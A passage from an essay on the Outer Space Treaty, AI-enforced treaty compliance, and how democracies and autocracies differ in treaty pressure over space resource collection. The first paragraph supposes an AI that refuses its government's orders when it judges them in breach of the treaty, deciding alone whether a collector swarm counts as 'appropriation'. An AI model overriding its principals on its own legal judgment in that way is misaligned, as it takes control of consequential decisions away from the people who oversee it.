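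Vague wording would be a particular problem if governments used AI to enforce treaties. An AI that refused orders in breach of the Outer Space Treaty would stop its government from annexing Mars. But if the government ordered it to build another million collectors, the AI would have to decide whether the swarm was still "use" or had become "appropriation", with no court decision or agreed limit to guide it. It might well conclude that the order was legal.

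The law may also restrain democracies more than autocracies. In a democracy, opposition politicians, companies and courts can hold a government to its treaties, though they sometimes fail. An autocrat who controls the courts and the press faces much less pressure at home to comply.

But an autocracy that was falling behind would have the most to gain from a strict limit. It could accuse a richer rival of breaking the law, ask other countries to withhold chips or launch sites, and appeal to the rival's own voters. That gives China and Russia a reason to want firm rules while American companies lead in launch, and the US a reason to oppose them. If the lead changed hands, each side would probably move toward the other's current legal position.
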